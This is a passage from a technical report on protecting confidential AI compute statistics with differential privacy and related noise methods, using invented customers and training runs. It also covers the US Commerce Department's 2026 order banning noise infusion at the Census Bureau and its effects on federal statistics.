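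The agency randomly picks a direction, up or down, for each company. If the chosen percentage is about 10%, it multiplies the company's figures by a random number close to 1.1 or 0.9. The figures for all of a company's sites change in the same direction, since otherwise the changes could cancel out and leave the company's total nearly exact. The two directions are equally likely, so the results are right on average.

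Suppose the six invented customers get factors of 1.1 and 0.9 in turn:

660 + 225 + 88 + 36 + 22 + 9 = 1,040

The published total is only 4% too high. Across all possible directions of the changes, the noise has a standard deviation of 66 million GPU-hours, about one-thirteenth of what differential privacy requires at ε = 1 without clipping. If 100 customers each used 10 million GPU-hours, the standard deviation would be 10 million, or 1% of the total, because most of the changes would cancel out.

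The noise is therefore largest where one firm dominates. Evans and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations on a Census Bureau table of companies' research and development spending. Of the table's 77 cells with figures, 11 failed the disclosure rule, and the noise changed these by 11.1% on average. Another 12 cells passed the rule, but the Bureau would have had to blank them to protect the 11. The noise changed those 12 by only 2.8%, so the Bureau could have published them with little distortion.

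However, protection depends partly on luck. With the exact total, Customer 2's upper limit for Customer 1 was 750 million GPU-hours. If Customer 2 subtracts its own 250 from the noisy total of 1,040, it gets 790, which is further from the true 600. But if all the noise had gone in the opposite direction, the published total would be 960 and Customer 2 would get 710, which is closer to 600 than the original limit was. In the research table, one of the 11 unsafe cells typically changed by less than 7%, the threshold Evans and colleagues used for a lot of noise. They proposed leaving such cells blank and flagging them as unreliable, along with any cell that had changed by 7% or more. Readers could often still derive the noisy figure from the rest of the table.

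The method has no ε, because its published figures rule out some true values completely. Differential privacy never allows a result that is possible with one data set and impossible with its neighbor. Suppose Customer 1 is alone in a cell, the agency publishes 660 million, and all factors lie between 0.8 and 0.9 or between 1.1 and 1.2. The true figure must then be between 550 and 600 million or between 733 and 825 million. If the trade press has reported that Customer 1 rents too few chips to reach 700 million, only the lower range remains.

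Disclosing one true figure can also expose others. Evans and colleagues keep the same factor for a firm's site in every table so that the tables agree. Suppose one cell shows 550 million GPU-hours for Customer 1's inference at one site, and the company announces that the true figure was 500 million. Anyone can then calculate that the factor was 1.1 and use it to recover the exact training figure for that site. The agency also has to keep the percentage and the distribution of the factors secret.

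### Weaker guarantees for larger customers

Seeman and colleagues kept a formal guarantee but gave up giving everyone the same one. In per-record differential privacy, the limit on what a table can reveal about a customer depends on that customer's size. The agency publishes a rule P, called the policy function, which turns any possible record r into a privacy loss. For any two data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ only by record r, the definition of differential privacy then applies with P(r) in place of ε and without δ:

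Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^P(r) × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

The agency can't publish a particular customer's privacy loss, because that would reveal the customer's size. But each customer knows its own use and can look up its loss in the rule.

The simplest mechanism is unit splitting. The agency divides each customer into pieces of at most, say, 40 million GPU-hours and adds enough noise to hide one piece. At ε = 1 per piece, the noise has a standard deviation of 57 million, the same as with a clipping limit of 40 million. Unlike clipping, splitting counts every GPU-hour, so the total before noise is 1,000 million instead of 190 million, and the error is under 6%. But larger customers get less privacy. Customer 1 has 15 pieces, so its privacy loss is 15, and a published figure can change a competitor's odds that Customer 1 took part by a factor of up to 3.3 million. Customers 4, 5 and 6 have one piece each,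 so their privacy loss is still 1.

Seeman and colleagues worked mostly with Gaussian noise and a different measure of privacy loss, in which splitting a record into m pieces multiplies its loss by m². *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (Finley, Caruso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company with 10,000 employees, whose record is split into 1,000 pieces of ten employees each. Its privacy loss is a million times that of a shop with five employees.

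To slow this growth, Finley and colleagues use noise that produces very large values more often. A competitor who sees a surprisingly high total then can't be sure whether a large customer or a large random number caused it. In one version, the probability density of noise y is proportional to

e^(−√(|y| ÷ s))

where s sets the scale of the noise, and a customer using x GPU-hours has a privacy loss of √(x ÷ s). The next table compares this noise with unit splitting on the invented data. In both cases the total has a standard deviation of 57 million.

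| Customer (invented) | GPU-hours, in millions | Privacy loss with splitting | Privacy loss with slowly scaling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | 600 | 15 | 10.8 |
| Customer 2 | 250 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Customer 3 | 80 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Customer 4 | 40 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Customer 5 | 20 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Customer 6 | 10 | 1 | 1.4 |

Customer 1 gains some protection, but a privacy loss of 10.8 still allows the odds to change by a factor of about 48,000. The four smallest customers are worse off. Finley and colleagues designed the method for more extreme differences in size. In their sample of 323,402 simulated workplaces, the median workplace had two employees and the largest had 19,589. In the invented market, the largest customer is only 60 times the size of the smallest.

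In their other method, the agency transforms the total, such as by taking its logarithm or fourth root, adds Gaussian noise and converts the result back. With the fourth root, the company with 10,000 employees has a loss of 12.5, compared with about 0.3 for the shop with five. But the noise grows with the total. When Finley and colleagues tested the logarithm on the simulated workplaces, at least three-quarters of the sums were off by more than 10%, even among the largest.

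Noise that did not grow with the total worked better, particularly for large sums. In a test on US cattle inventories by state, almost all errors were below 10%. But Finley and colleagues used the medians of the confidential data to set the amount of noise, which an agency couldn't do without weakening the privacy guarantee. Unit splitting also did well in tests. On the simulated heavy-tailed data, Seeman and colleagues got a median error of 10%, and fewer than 1% of records had more than the basic privacy loss.

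These tests are weak evidence about how the method would work in a compute market. In the County Business Patterns test, Seeman and colleagues used only sums with at least 100 workplaces. A rule that gives a few firms weaker protection still protects nearly everyone when hundreds of firms contribute, but when there are only six customers, the ones with weaker protection account for most of the market.

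The more basic objection is about fairness. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* that giving some firms strictly weaker guarantees than others is hard to defend as public policy. Finley and colleagues reply that large firms often have to disclose much about themselves anyway, so further disclosure harms them less. That is plausible for payrolls and for a cloud company's revenue, but much less convincing for the training compute of a leading AI developer, which may be both the largest user and the company with the most to hide.

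### Hiding a range of values

Webb and colleagues prefer to change the guarantee so that it stops outsiders from estimating a business's figures too closely. They see little point in hiding whether a large business is in the data, because its existence is rarely a secret. One motive was the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (the QCEW of their title), for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds about 60% of some 3.6 million figures.

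Under their definition, the agency puts an interval around each firm's true value and makes the values inside it hard to tell apart. They recommend basing the interval on square roots. For a firm with value x, it runs from

(√x − γ)² to (√x + γ)²

where γ sets the width. If GPU-hours are in millions and γ is 2, the interval for Customer 1 runs from 506 to 702, and the interval for Customer 6 runs from 1.4 to 26.6. Larger customers thus get a wider interval in GPU-hours but a narrower one as a percentage of their use.

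A second parameter, μ, sets how hard it is to distinguish two values in the interval. Suppose μ = 1 and a competitor wants to know whether Customer 1 used 600 or 700 million GPU-hours. If the competitor accepts a 5% risk of concluding 700 when the true figure is 600, it will correctly identify a true figure of 700 at most 26% of the time, whatever method it uses.

To achieve this, the agency can take the square root of the total, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of γ ÷ μ, square the result and correct for a small bias. For the invented total, the error has a standard deviation of about 127 million GPU-hours, or 13%. That is accurate enough to detect a doubling in compute use, but not 10% growth. The error is smaller than the 849 million GPU-hours because this method gives weaker protection, and does little to hide whether Customer 1 used 600 million GPU-hours or none.

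Haney and colleagues took a related approach in 2017 for US statistics that link employers with their workers. Webb and colleagues describe it as one of the earliest formal methods for business data. The method protects each firm's figures to within a fixed percentage, by adding Laplace noise to the logarithm of a total or by other means. In the invented market at ε = 1, noise that hides a 10% change in any one customer's use would have a standard deviation of about 14% of the total.

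Webb and colleagues object to protecting every firm by the same percentage. For a shop with three employees, a range of 10% either way is 2.7 to 3.3, which hides nothing. A company like Disneyland doesn't need a range as wide as 10%, because it already says publicly that it has about 36,000 workers. The argument about small firms also applies to small AI customers, but the one about large firms depends on companies publishing their rough size, and leading AI developers publish little about their training compute. An agency might therefore want to give the largest customers a wider interval than the square-root rule does and accept a noisier total.

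### Statistics that need less noise

An agency can also publish statistics that no single customer can change much. Seeman and colleagues recommend ordinary differential privacy for counts and medians, even where sums need a per-record guarantee.

If Customer 1 increased its use tenfold, the median customer's use would stay the same. To publish the median, the agency could prepare a list of values, such as 5, 15, 50, 150, 500 and 1,500 million GPU-hours, and draw one at random, giving more weight to values that split the customers more evenly into those above and those below. In the invented market, 50 million has three customers on each side. At ε = 1, the agency would draw it about 58% of the time and 150 million about 21% of the time. This is surprisingly accurate for six customers. But the median describes a typical customer, and most oversight questions are about the largest.

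Counting customers in tenfold size classes gives a better view of the largest customers. Four invented customers used 10 million to 100 million GPU-hours, and two used 100 million to 1 billion. The noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4, as it does for counts of training runs. That is too much for counts of four and two, but it would be small with 100 customers in each class.

However, readers can't turn these counts into an accurate total. If they assume about 32 million GPU-hours for each customer in the lower class and 316 million for each in the upper class, exact counts would give an estimate of 759 million. The noise would add an error with a standard deviation of about 450 million, because one extra customer in the upper class adds 316 million. Together, the errors from the assumed sizes and the noise are about as large as the error from clipping at 250.

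Growth ranges work in the same way. The agency could count how many customers reduced their use, increased it by up to half, increased it by more than half but less than double, or at least doubled it. Each customer falls into one range, so the noise is again 1.4 customers per count at ε = 1. But if Customer 1 doubled its use and nobody else's changed, the table would show growth at one customer out of six, while total compute use had risen by 60%. The agency would need another source to learn how much compute the largest customer had added.

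## Publishing every month or quarter under a fixed privacy limit

Noise limits what a single table can reveal, but an agency that publishes every quarter releases 20 tables in five years, largely about the same customers, and readers can combine them. If a customer does ten training runs every quarter, averaging the 20 tables partly cancels out the random errors but leaves the customer's ten runs in the average. The agency therefore needs a limit, called a privacy budget, on the total privacy loss from all its releases.

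### How privacy losses add up

Under the basic composition rule, two releases with privacy losses of ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂ (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010, *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*). If one table can change a competitor's odds by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and another by at most e^ε₂, the two together can change them by a factor of at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

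Suppose a customer does one run in each of 20 quarters, and the agency promises that customer an ε of 1 over the whole five years. Each report then gets an ε of 0.05, and the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of

√2 ÷ 0.05 = 28 runs

If the agency published monthly and the customer did one run a month, each of the 60 reports would get an ε of about 0.017, and the standard deviation would be 85. The monthly counts would also be smaller. The lowest band of the invented table has 40 runs a quarter, or about 13 a month. The quarterly noise is too small to hide the largest invented customers, who did ten runs each in one quarter. To hide one of them for five years, the agency would need a standard deviation of 283.

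### Counting the losses more precisely

Simple addition assumes the worst case, in which every report changes the odds as much as possible and in the same direction. When the noise in each report is independent, this is very unlikely. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, take advantage of this with a definition called zero-concentrated differential privacy. For all neighboring data sets D₁ and D₂ and every α > 1, it requires

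D_α(M(D₁) ‖ M(D₂)) ≤ ρ × α

D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and a smaller ρ means stronger protection. The ρ values of separate releases add up, just as ε does. But Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a cost of only

ρ = Δ² ÷ (2σ²)

A report's privacy loss, ρ, is inversely proportional to the square of the noise's standard deviation, σ, so the agency can cut ρ to one-twentieth by multiplying σ by √20, or about 4.5. With a total ρ of 0.5, a single report needs a σ of 1. With 20 reports, each gets a ρ of 0.025 and needs a σ of about 4.5. With 60 monthly reports, each needs a σ of about 7.7.

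The drop from 28 to 4.5 overstates the improvement, because the two guarantees are not equally strong. A release with an ε of 1 always has a ρ of at most 0.5, but the reverse isn't true. With a ρ of 0.5, there is about a 31% chance that the reports will shift a competitor's odds toward the truth by more than a factor of 2.7, which an ε of 1 would never allow. Bun and Steinke's conversion formula turns a ρ of 0.5 into an ε of 5.3 with a δ of 10^−5. The next table compares the guarantees on an equal basis, again for a customer with one run per report.

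| Limit over five years | Noise | Standard deviation, 20 quarterly reports | Standard deviation, 60 monthly reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | Laplace | 28 | 85 |
| ε = 1, δ = 10^−5 | Gaussian | 22 | 38 |
| ε = 5.3 | Laplace | 5.3 | 16 |
| ρ = 0.5, or ε = 5.3 with δ = 10^−5 | Gaussian | 4.5 | 7.7 |

Most of the drop therefore comes from accepting a weaker guarantee. The better accounting reduces the noise by about a fifth for quarterly reports and by more than half for monthly ones.

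### Protecting runs instead of customers

Privacy losses add up only when several releases use data about the same privacy unit. Henzinger and Safavi, in *Securing Dynamic Data*, give the example of elementary schools that each publish noisy statistics about their own students. Since no student attends two of the schools, each student loses no more privacy when all the schools publish than when only their own school does.

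If the agency counts each run only in the quarter when it ends, each run appears in just one report. The agency can then keep publishing indefinitely at an ε of 1 per run, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1.4 in each band.

But this doesn't protect the customers behind the runs. Dwork, Naor and colleagues consider event-level privacy, which hides single events, enough for a website where people check their flu symptoms, because most people use it about once. For a search engine, they want user-level privacy, which hides a person's entire history. AI developers are more like search engine users because they come back every quarter.

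A customer with one run in each of 20 quarters has a combined privacy loss of 20. Suppose all its runs fall in one band, and a competitor knows about everyone else's runs in that band. The competitor can subtract those runs from each report and add up what remains. The total is 20 runs plus noise with a standard deviation of 6.3, which is enough to distinguish a customer that trained steadily for five years from one that had no runs.

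Overlapping reports weaken even the protection of single runs. Ted points out that LinkedIn publishes monthly hiring statistics that each cover three months, so each hire appears in three reports and has three times the privacy loss. A compute agency would have the same problem if every quarter it published a total for the past four quarters with fresh noise. It can avoid the extra loss by adding up the four quarterly figures it has already published. The noise in that sum has a standard deviation of 2.8.

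### Running totals and the tree mechanism

Some questions require a running total, such as the number of runs above 10^26 FLOP since the survey began. Adding up the published quarterly figures causes no further privacy loss, but the errors accumulate. The standard deviation of the error in the total is 4.0 after eight quarters and 6.3 after 20.

Dwork, Naor and colleagues and Chan, Shi and Song (2010) independently proposed a method that slows this growth, the tree mechanism. With eight quarters and an ε of 1, it works as follows:

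1. The agency groups the quarters into blocks at four levels. There are eight single quarters, four pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8), two blocks of four (1–4 and 5–8) and one block of all eight.
2. Each run belongs to one block at every level, so it enters four counts. The agency therefore gives each count an ε of 0.25, which means noise with a standard deviation of 5.7.
3. When a block is complete, the agency adds noise to its count once and stores the result.
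4. To publish a running total, the agency adds up the fewest blocks that cover the period. For the first seven quarters, these are 1–4, 5–6 and 7. For all eight, it needs only one block.

The tree's total for seven quarters has a standard deviation of √3 × 5.7, or 9.8, compared with 3.7 from simply adding up the seven quarterly figures. The tree is therefore much worse with only eight quarters. It does better over many periods because its error grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of periods, while the simple sum's error grows with the square root. With Laplace noise, the tree's largest error drops below the simple sum's at roughly 1,000 periods, which takes less than three years with daily reports but 250 years with quarterly ones.

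Gaussian noise helps the tree considerably. Under zero-concentrated differential privacy, the two methods break even at around 20 reports, so a quarterly compute survey can do without the tree for its first five years. With 60 monthly reports, the tree's largest error is about 30% smaller than the other method's. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves that no method's worst error can grow more slowly than the tree's as the series gets longer, even if the agency knows all the data in advance. Other methods can still improve on the tree by a constant factor.

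### Budgets that renew

Many organizations avoid a lifetime limit by starting a new budget each day, week or month. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar et al., 2020) describes daily figures that Google published during the pandemic on how people's movements had changed. The privacy unit is one user's data on one day. For each user and day, the figures on visits to public places have an ε of up to 1.76, and those on time at home and time at work have 0.44 each, for a total of up to 2.64. The budget resets each day, so the total over 30 days can reach about 79.

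Apple received more criticism for a similar system, partly for not explaining it. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the settings by examining Apple's software. Each item a device sent had an ε of only 1 or 2, but the settings allowed a total ε of 16 a day across the four features Apple had first announced. One of these didn't yet seem to work on Macs, so the real maximum there was 6 a day. The budget renewed daily, and any unused part rolled over. If a user typed no emoji for 20 days, their device could then use 20 days' worth of the emoji budget in two days.

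Tang and colleagues wanted Apple to publish its settings and limit the total privacy loss over a device's lifetime. They also found that a test version of the next iPhone software had raised the daily allowance for privacy loss by at least 29. Providers would have little reason to trust an agency that could change its privacy budget this quietly.

Renewal removes any fixed limit on what readers can learn about a customer's lasting habits. Suppose the agency gives each customer an ε of 1 a year. What a customer did in any one year stays well protected, but the published figures could change a competitor's odds about the customer's general behavior by a factor of up to 148 over five years and up to 22,000 over ten.

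For AI compute, this may be a reasonable trade-off. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, the largest run five years ago was about one two-thousandth the size of today's largest, so its details probably matter little to competitors. Renewal works less well for continuing patterns, such as a long relationship between a developer and a provider, which don't go out of date in the same way.

The length of the period also matters, and there is no simple conversion for deciding whether a daily or a monthly budget is safer. Ted compares an ε of 0.2 per day with an ε of 3 per month. The daily budget protects a single day better, but the monthly budget protects the whole month better, because by simple addition the daily budget allows a loss of 6 over 30 days.

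With a budget tied to the calendar, an agency with a yearly ε of 1 could also use all of it in December and all of the next year's in January, for a total privacy loss of 2 within two months. A sliding-window guarantee prevents this by limiting the loss over any four consecutive quarters. The easiest way to meet it is to use 0.25 every quarter. For a customer with one run per quarter, the noise then has a standard deviation of 5.7, compared with 28 under the five-year limit. Bairaktari and colleagues mention a variant in which the protection of each event weakens gradually as the event gets older.

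### Late corrections

Providers will sometimes find mistakes after publication. Suppose the agency published 6.8 for the middle band, where the exact count was 6, and Provider A then reports a run it had missed. If the agency keeps the same noise and publishes 7.8, anyone can subtract the old figure and see that exactly one run was missing. If it draws fresh noise, it hides the correction, but the six other runs have appeared in two releases and their privacy loss has doubled.

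Counting the late run in the next quarter's report is usually better. The run still appears only once, and the earlier quarter's count is too low by one, which is less than the standard deviation of the noise. The agency should announce this rule in advance so readers know a quarter's count can include runs that ended earlier.

A change of method is harder because it affects many old figures at once. Google estimated a single correction factor for a group of figures. It added up the noisy figures it had already published, recalculated their sum with the new method, and added noise to the new sum using typically 10% of the usual privacy budget. It then used the ratio of the two sums to make old and new figures comparable.

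This works less well with small counts. Suppose the agency finds a better way to estimate FLOP that would have put 184 of last year's runs in the lowest band instead of 160. At an ε of 0.1, the new sum has noise with a standard deviation of 14, so the correction factor would be 1.15, give or take 0.09. The agency would know that its old counts were probably too low but not by how much. It might do better to leave the old series unrevised and start a new one.

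### Unplanned questions from officials

Officials will also want figures that no table contains, such as how many runs used the newest chips in the South. If the agency can calculate a figure from the published tables, doing so uses none of the privacy budget. Otherwise, it has to use part of the budget to answer, and once the budget is gone, it has to refuse.

LinkedIn runs a system of this kind for marketers, who can ask how users engage with their content. According to Ted, each answer has an ε of 0.15, and a monthly cap holds the total to 34.9 per marketer. The system gives the same answer to a question repeated on the same day, so marketers can't average out the noise by asking again. But an official could ask for the number of runs above 10^26 FLOP one day and the number in each region the next, then add up the regions to get a second estimate of the total. The agency therefore has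 to count every new question against its privacy budget, even one that seems to repeat an old one. An ε of 34.9 guarantees almost no privacy, so the agency would also need a far lower cap than LinkedIn's.

Dwork, Naor and colleagues warn of "mission creep", the pressure to use data for purposes other than the original one. They designed counters that store only noisy values, so even someone who seizes the computer's memory learns little about any single event. An agency that kept no exact records could resist this pressure more easily, but it could not recalculate old counts or answer new questions about them.

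### A possible release calendar

The following calendar gives each run a lifetime ε of 1. It uses Laplace noise and merges the two top size bands.

| Release | When | ε per run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and runs above 10^26 | February, May, August and November | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Yearly sums of the quarterly counts | February | 0 | 4.7 |
| Runs by region, for the past year | March | 0.2 | 7.1 |
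| Answer to one question from officials about the past year's runs | On request | 0.1 | 14 |
| Recalculation after a change of method | At most once for each year's runs | 0.1 | 14 |

If all four quarters matched the invented one, the noise in the quarterly counts would be about 6% in the lower band and 34% in the upper one. In the yearly sums, it would be 3% and 17%. The yearly sums would be accurate enough to follow yearly growth in both bands, but quarterly changes in the upper band would mostly be noise.

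The agency should publish on the scheduled dates even if no large runs took place. If it issued a special report whenever a developer passed a new size, the date of the report would reveal the run. Any reserve not used for a year's runs should expire, so that officials can't accumulate it to answer one very precise question. GPU-hours are not on the publication calendar because hiding the largest run would require too much noise.

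Because the calendar protects only individual runs, a customer that does 40 runs a year could have a privacy loss of 40 in that year alone. To protect customers over five years, the agency could instead publish only a yearly count of customers in each size class. With a total ρ of 0.5 across the five yearly tables, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of 2.2 customers.

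## What the Census Bureau's adoption and loss of noise shows

A release calendar with a privacy budget works only if the agency can keep adding noise for as long as the calendar runs. The US Census Bureau started using differential privacy in 2008 and applied it to the whole population in 2020, but in June 2026 an order from its parent department stopped it from adding noise.

### From commuting maps to the 2020 census

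The Bureau first used the method for OnTheMap, an online tool that shows where American workers live and work. Exact data could have revealed, for example, where the only employee of a small shop lived. The Bureau therefore published records of artificial commuters, using a model that drew their homes at random from a blurred version of the real residential pattern. The process satisfied a slightly weakened form of differential privacy.

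From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau protected the census mainly by swapping household records, until its reconstruction experiment showed how much the tables still revealed. According to Desfontaines in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Bureau then tried several alternatives and chose differential privacy because it kept the tables most useful of the methods that stopped the reconstruction attack.

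The 2020 system, called the TopDown Algorithm, works from the largest areas to the smallest:

1. The Bureau counts people by characteristics such as race and voting age at every level, from the nation through states, counties and tracts to blocks. It adds Gaussian noise to each count.
2. It adjusts the national figures so that they agree with each other and none is negative.
3. It adjusts the state figures to add up to the national ones, then the county figures to add up to the state ones, and so on down to the blocks.
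4. It turns the result into a list of artificial records, one per person, and produces the published tables from that list.

The same steps would work for training runs. Suppose the 47 invented runs took place in three regions, with 30 in the North, 12 in the South and 5 in the West. The agency adds noise and gets 48 for the country and 31.2, 10.4 and 3.1 for the regions, which add up to 44.7. It spreads the missing 3.3 evenly to get 32.3, 11.5 and 4.2, then rounds to 32, 12 and 4. The table now adds up, and the national figure contains one random error instead of three. However, because no count can go below zero and the totals are fixed, this kind of adjustment tends to overstate the counts for nearly empty areas and slightly understate those for full ones.

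In 2020 the Bureau kept a few figures exact: each state's population, the number of homes in each block, and the number of prisons, dormitories and similar buildings of each type in each block. In 2010 it had also kept every block's population exact, so local officials now saw noise in those counts for the first time.

Users who tried test versions on 2010 data asked for more accuracy, and the Bureau raised ε several times. One version had an ε of 4.5, and the April 2021 version had 12.2. In June 2021 the Bureau settled on 19.61 for the tables that states use to draw voting districts, made up of 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on homes. At 19.61, the mathematical guarantee alone is very weak, because it allows the tables to shift the odds anyone assigns to a fact about a person by a factor of up to about 330 million. An attacker would rarely get near that limit, because the Bureau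 spread the privacy loss over a huge number of counts.

In tests of the April version, the Bureau reported an average error of about 5 people in a county's population and 3 people in a block's. It estimated that ordinary counting mistakes, such as missing a resident or counting one twice, already caused an average error of about 6 people per block. But the noise produced some results that were impossible or very unlikely, such as blocks where children lived without adults. The Bureau advised users to combine blocks into larger areas.

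Alabama sued in March 2021, arguing that the law entitled it to real counts for drawing its districts, and 16 other states supported it. In June, a panel of three federal judges refused to stop the Bureau, partly because the Bureau had not yet published the tables and Alabama couldn't show that they would harm the state. Alabama dropped the case in September, so the court never decided whether the noise was lawful.

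### The order of June 4, 2026

Five years later, the Commerce Department prohibited all use of noise infusion. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), usually called DAO 216-26, states, "Any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies." The order makes coarsening the preferred method for all products. It allows suppression only as a last resort, when the law rules out coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

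The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to entries in a dataset, but it doesn't list the techniques this covers. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that Bureau leaders listed them at a statistics conference on August 2. They named differential privacy, record swapping and random perturbation, as well as artificial records when these are the final published product. Multiplying each firm's figure by a secret factor almost certainly counts as random perturbation.

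Some random methods remain legal, including probabilistic rounding. An agency using it to round the 6 runs in the invented middle band to a multiple of 5 would publish 5 with 80% probability and 10 with 20% probability, for an average of exactly 6. But the single run in the top band would appear as 0 or 5, and an empty band always appears as 0, so a published 5 would prove that at least one run took place. A count published with Laplace noise never proves this. Hart (2026) adds in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the Bureau excludes probabilistic rounding from the 2030 census and requires separate approval for each product that uses it.

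The order binds only the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which produces the national accounts, so it would apply to a compute survey only if one of them ran it. Other parts of Commerce are free to use noise, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and NIST, which commissioned the guidelines on differential privacy. The order also doesn't bind the Department of Energy, which is outside Commerce.

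| Who publishes the compute statistics | Does the order apply? |
|---|---|
| Census Bureau or BEA | Yes |
| Census Bureau, paid by another agency, using data that the Bureau's or BEA's confidentiality laws protect | Yes |
| Census Bureau, paid by another agency, using no such data | No |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, or NIST | No |
| Department of Energy | No |

The two rows on paid work are easy to confuse. *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026), a guide from North Carolina's state data center, describes products made under contract for other agencies as exempt, but the order exempts them only if they use no data protected by those laws. If the Department of Energy hired the Census Bureau to survey data centers, the ban could therefore still apply through the Bureau's usual confidentiality law.

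A table that only officials see may also be exempt, whoever produces it. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the government's definition of a statistical product covers information published or otherwise made available for public use. The order also exempts data that the Census Bureau, BEA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics share with each other under certain laws.

Agencies outside the order may still hesitate to use noise. At the August conference, Bureau officials said that the White House budget office had repeatedly raised concerns about noise and that the government had coordinated the change across agencies. The Association of Public Data Users points out in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that other agencies often adopt methods the Census Bureau has researched. Without that research, a compute agency would have to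 do more of the work itself.

### Business statistics

The ban has changed business statistics less than population statistics, because many business statistics never used noise. Acting director George Cook explains in the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* that suppression already protects most of the bureau's economic indicators. The Quarterly Financial Report, which covers companies' income and balance sheets, had switched to noise and will return to suppression.

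County Business Patterns, the local statistics on jobs and payrolls, is harder to protect without noise because many of its cells have few firms. It has long relied on noise, and the Bureau is looking for alternatives, including giving different users access to different levels of detail. BEA moved faster, leaving noise out of its June 10 report on new foreign investment in the United States, which came six days after the order.

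One large program, Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics, still uses noise despite the ban. It includes OnTheMap, the Bureau's first product with differential privacy, and links workers to employers through unemployment-insurance records that states supply voluntarily. About a dozen states have agreements that require noise. Hart reports that the Bureau treats the program as a single product and will keep using noise in it until those agreements change.

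### Delays to the American Community Survey

The American Community Survey asks a sample of households each year about subjects such as income, work and housing. The Bureau normally publishes one-year figures in September and five-year figures in December. On August 4, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was still deciding when to release the 2025 one-year figures while it looked for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations that use census data, complained to the Commerce Secretary in September that the delay resulted directly from the order.

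The one-year figures came out on October 29, about six weeks late. On the same day, the Connecticut data organization CTData examined a sample of tables with small cells and found no conclusive evidence that the Bureau was publishing less than in the previous four years (*The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026). This is mildly reassuring, but the main one-year tables cover only areas with at least 65,000 residents, where the risk of disclosure is lowest. CTData also compared how much data was available, which doesn't show how well the tables protect people.

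The five-year figures will be a harder test because they cover much smaller places. As of December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) aimed to release them in January 2027. They will combine four years of data with noise and one year without. The 2029 edition will be the first entirely free of new noise.

The Census Bureau has more work left to do for the 2030 census. Before the ban, it had listed ten candidate methods for protecting block populations, according to its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*. These included suppression, rounding, three kinds of swapping, artificial data and noise. The Bureau now plans to publish a trial product in mid-2027. Its leaders warned in August that the last redistricting file without any noise dates from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and block figures for only some areas.

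### Accuracy and trust

The department put accuracy first, but the order gives no detailed reasons for banning noise. Bureau leaders gave some at the conference. They argued that noise weakens trust because it changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain to users, whereas users can see when an agency has rounded or withheld a figure. In Hart's account, Cook said that under the order the Bureau would "disseminate more or less what it's collected."

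This is a better description of an exact table than of a rounded one. APDU argues that noise often gives more accurate results than older methods such as rounding. For run counts, noise is no more accurate in a single cell, but it can be when small cells are added together. Rounding to the nearest 5 produces a typical error of 1.4 runs if the last digits are evenly spread, the same as Laplace noise at ε = 1, and rounding is never off by more than 2. But if a detailed table has 20 cells with one run each, rounding turns every cell into 0, and so their sum is 0 too. With noise, the sum is still 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.3. The agency could round the total separately and publish 20, but then, as Quinterno points out, the table would not add up.

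Rounding also protects runs less predictably than Laplace noise, which would protect each run equally. Suppose a competitor knows of two runs above 10^26 FLOP and suspects a third. An agency that rounds to the nearest 5 publishes 0 for two runs and 5 for three, so the competitor learns for certain whether the third run took place. If the competitor instead knows of three runs and suspects a fourth, the agency publishes 5 either way and the competitor learns nothing.

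Withholding data has similar drawbacks. In August, Salil Vadhan told the news site Talking Points Memo that he feared the American Community Survey would need "very, very aggressive coarsening and suppression." The October tables don't support his fear so far, but they don't cover the small areas where it is most plausible.

The Bureau's critics can point out that swapping had altered records for decades without a comparable outcry. Desfontaines thinks much of the anger in 2020 arose because the new method made errors impossible to ignore. Some of the distrust also rested on a false claim by right-wing influencers, reported by TPM, that the method had added people to Democratic states in the census count. The method could not have moved congressional seats between states, because the Bureau kept state populations exact.

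There is also a dispute over who should decide how to balance accuracy and confidentiality. Michael Hawes, a Census Bureau statistician who chaired the conference session, called that balance "inherently a policy decision." Hart agrees, and cites ε as a policy choice that Bureau staff had long presented as technical. The rise in ε from 4.5 to 19.61 supports him, since no theorem determined either number. But at least three audience members objected that a department can put accuracy first without choosing the method. Their objection is persuasive, because the department could have set accuracy targets and let statisticians find the best way to meet them, with or without noise.

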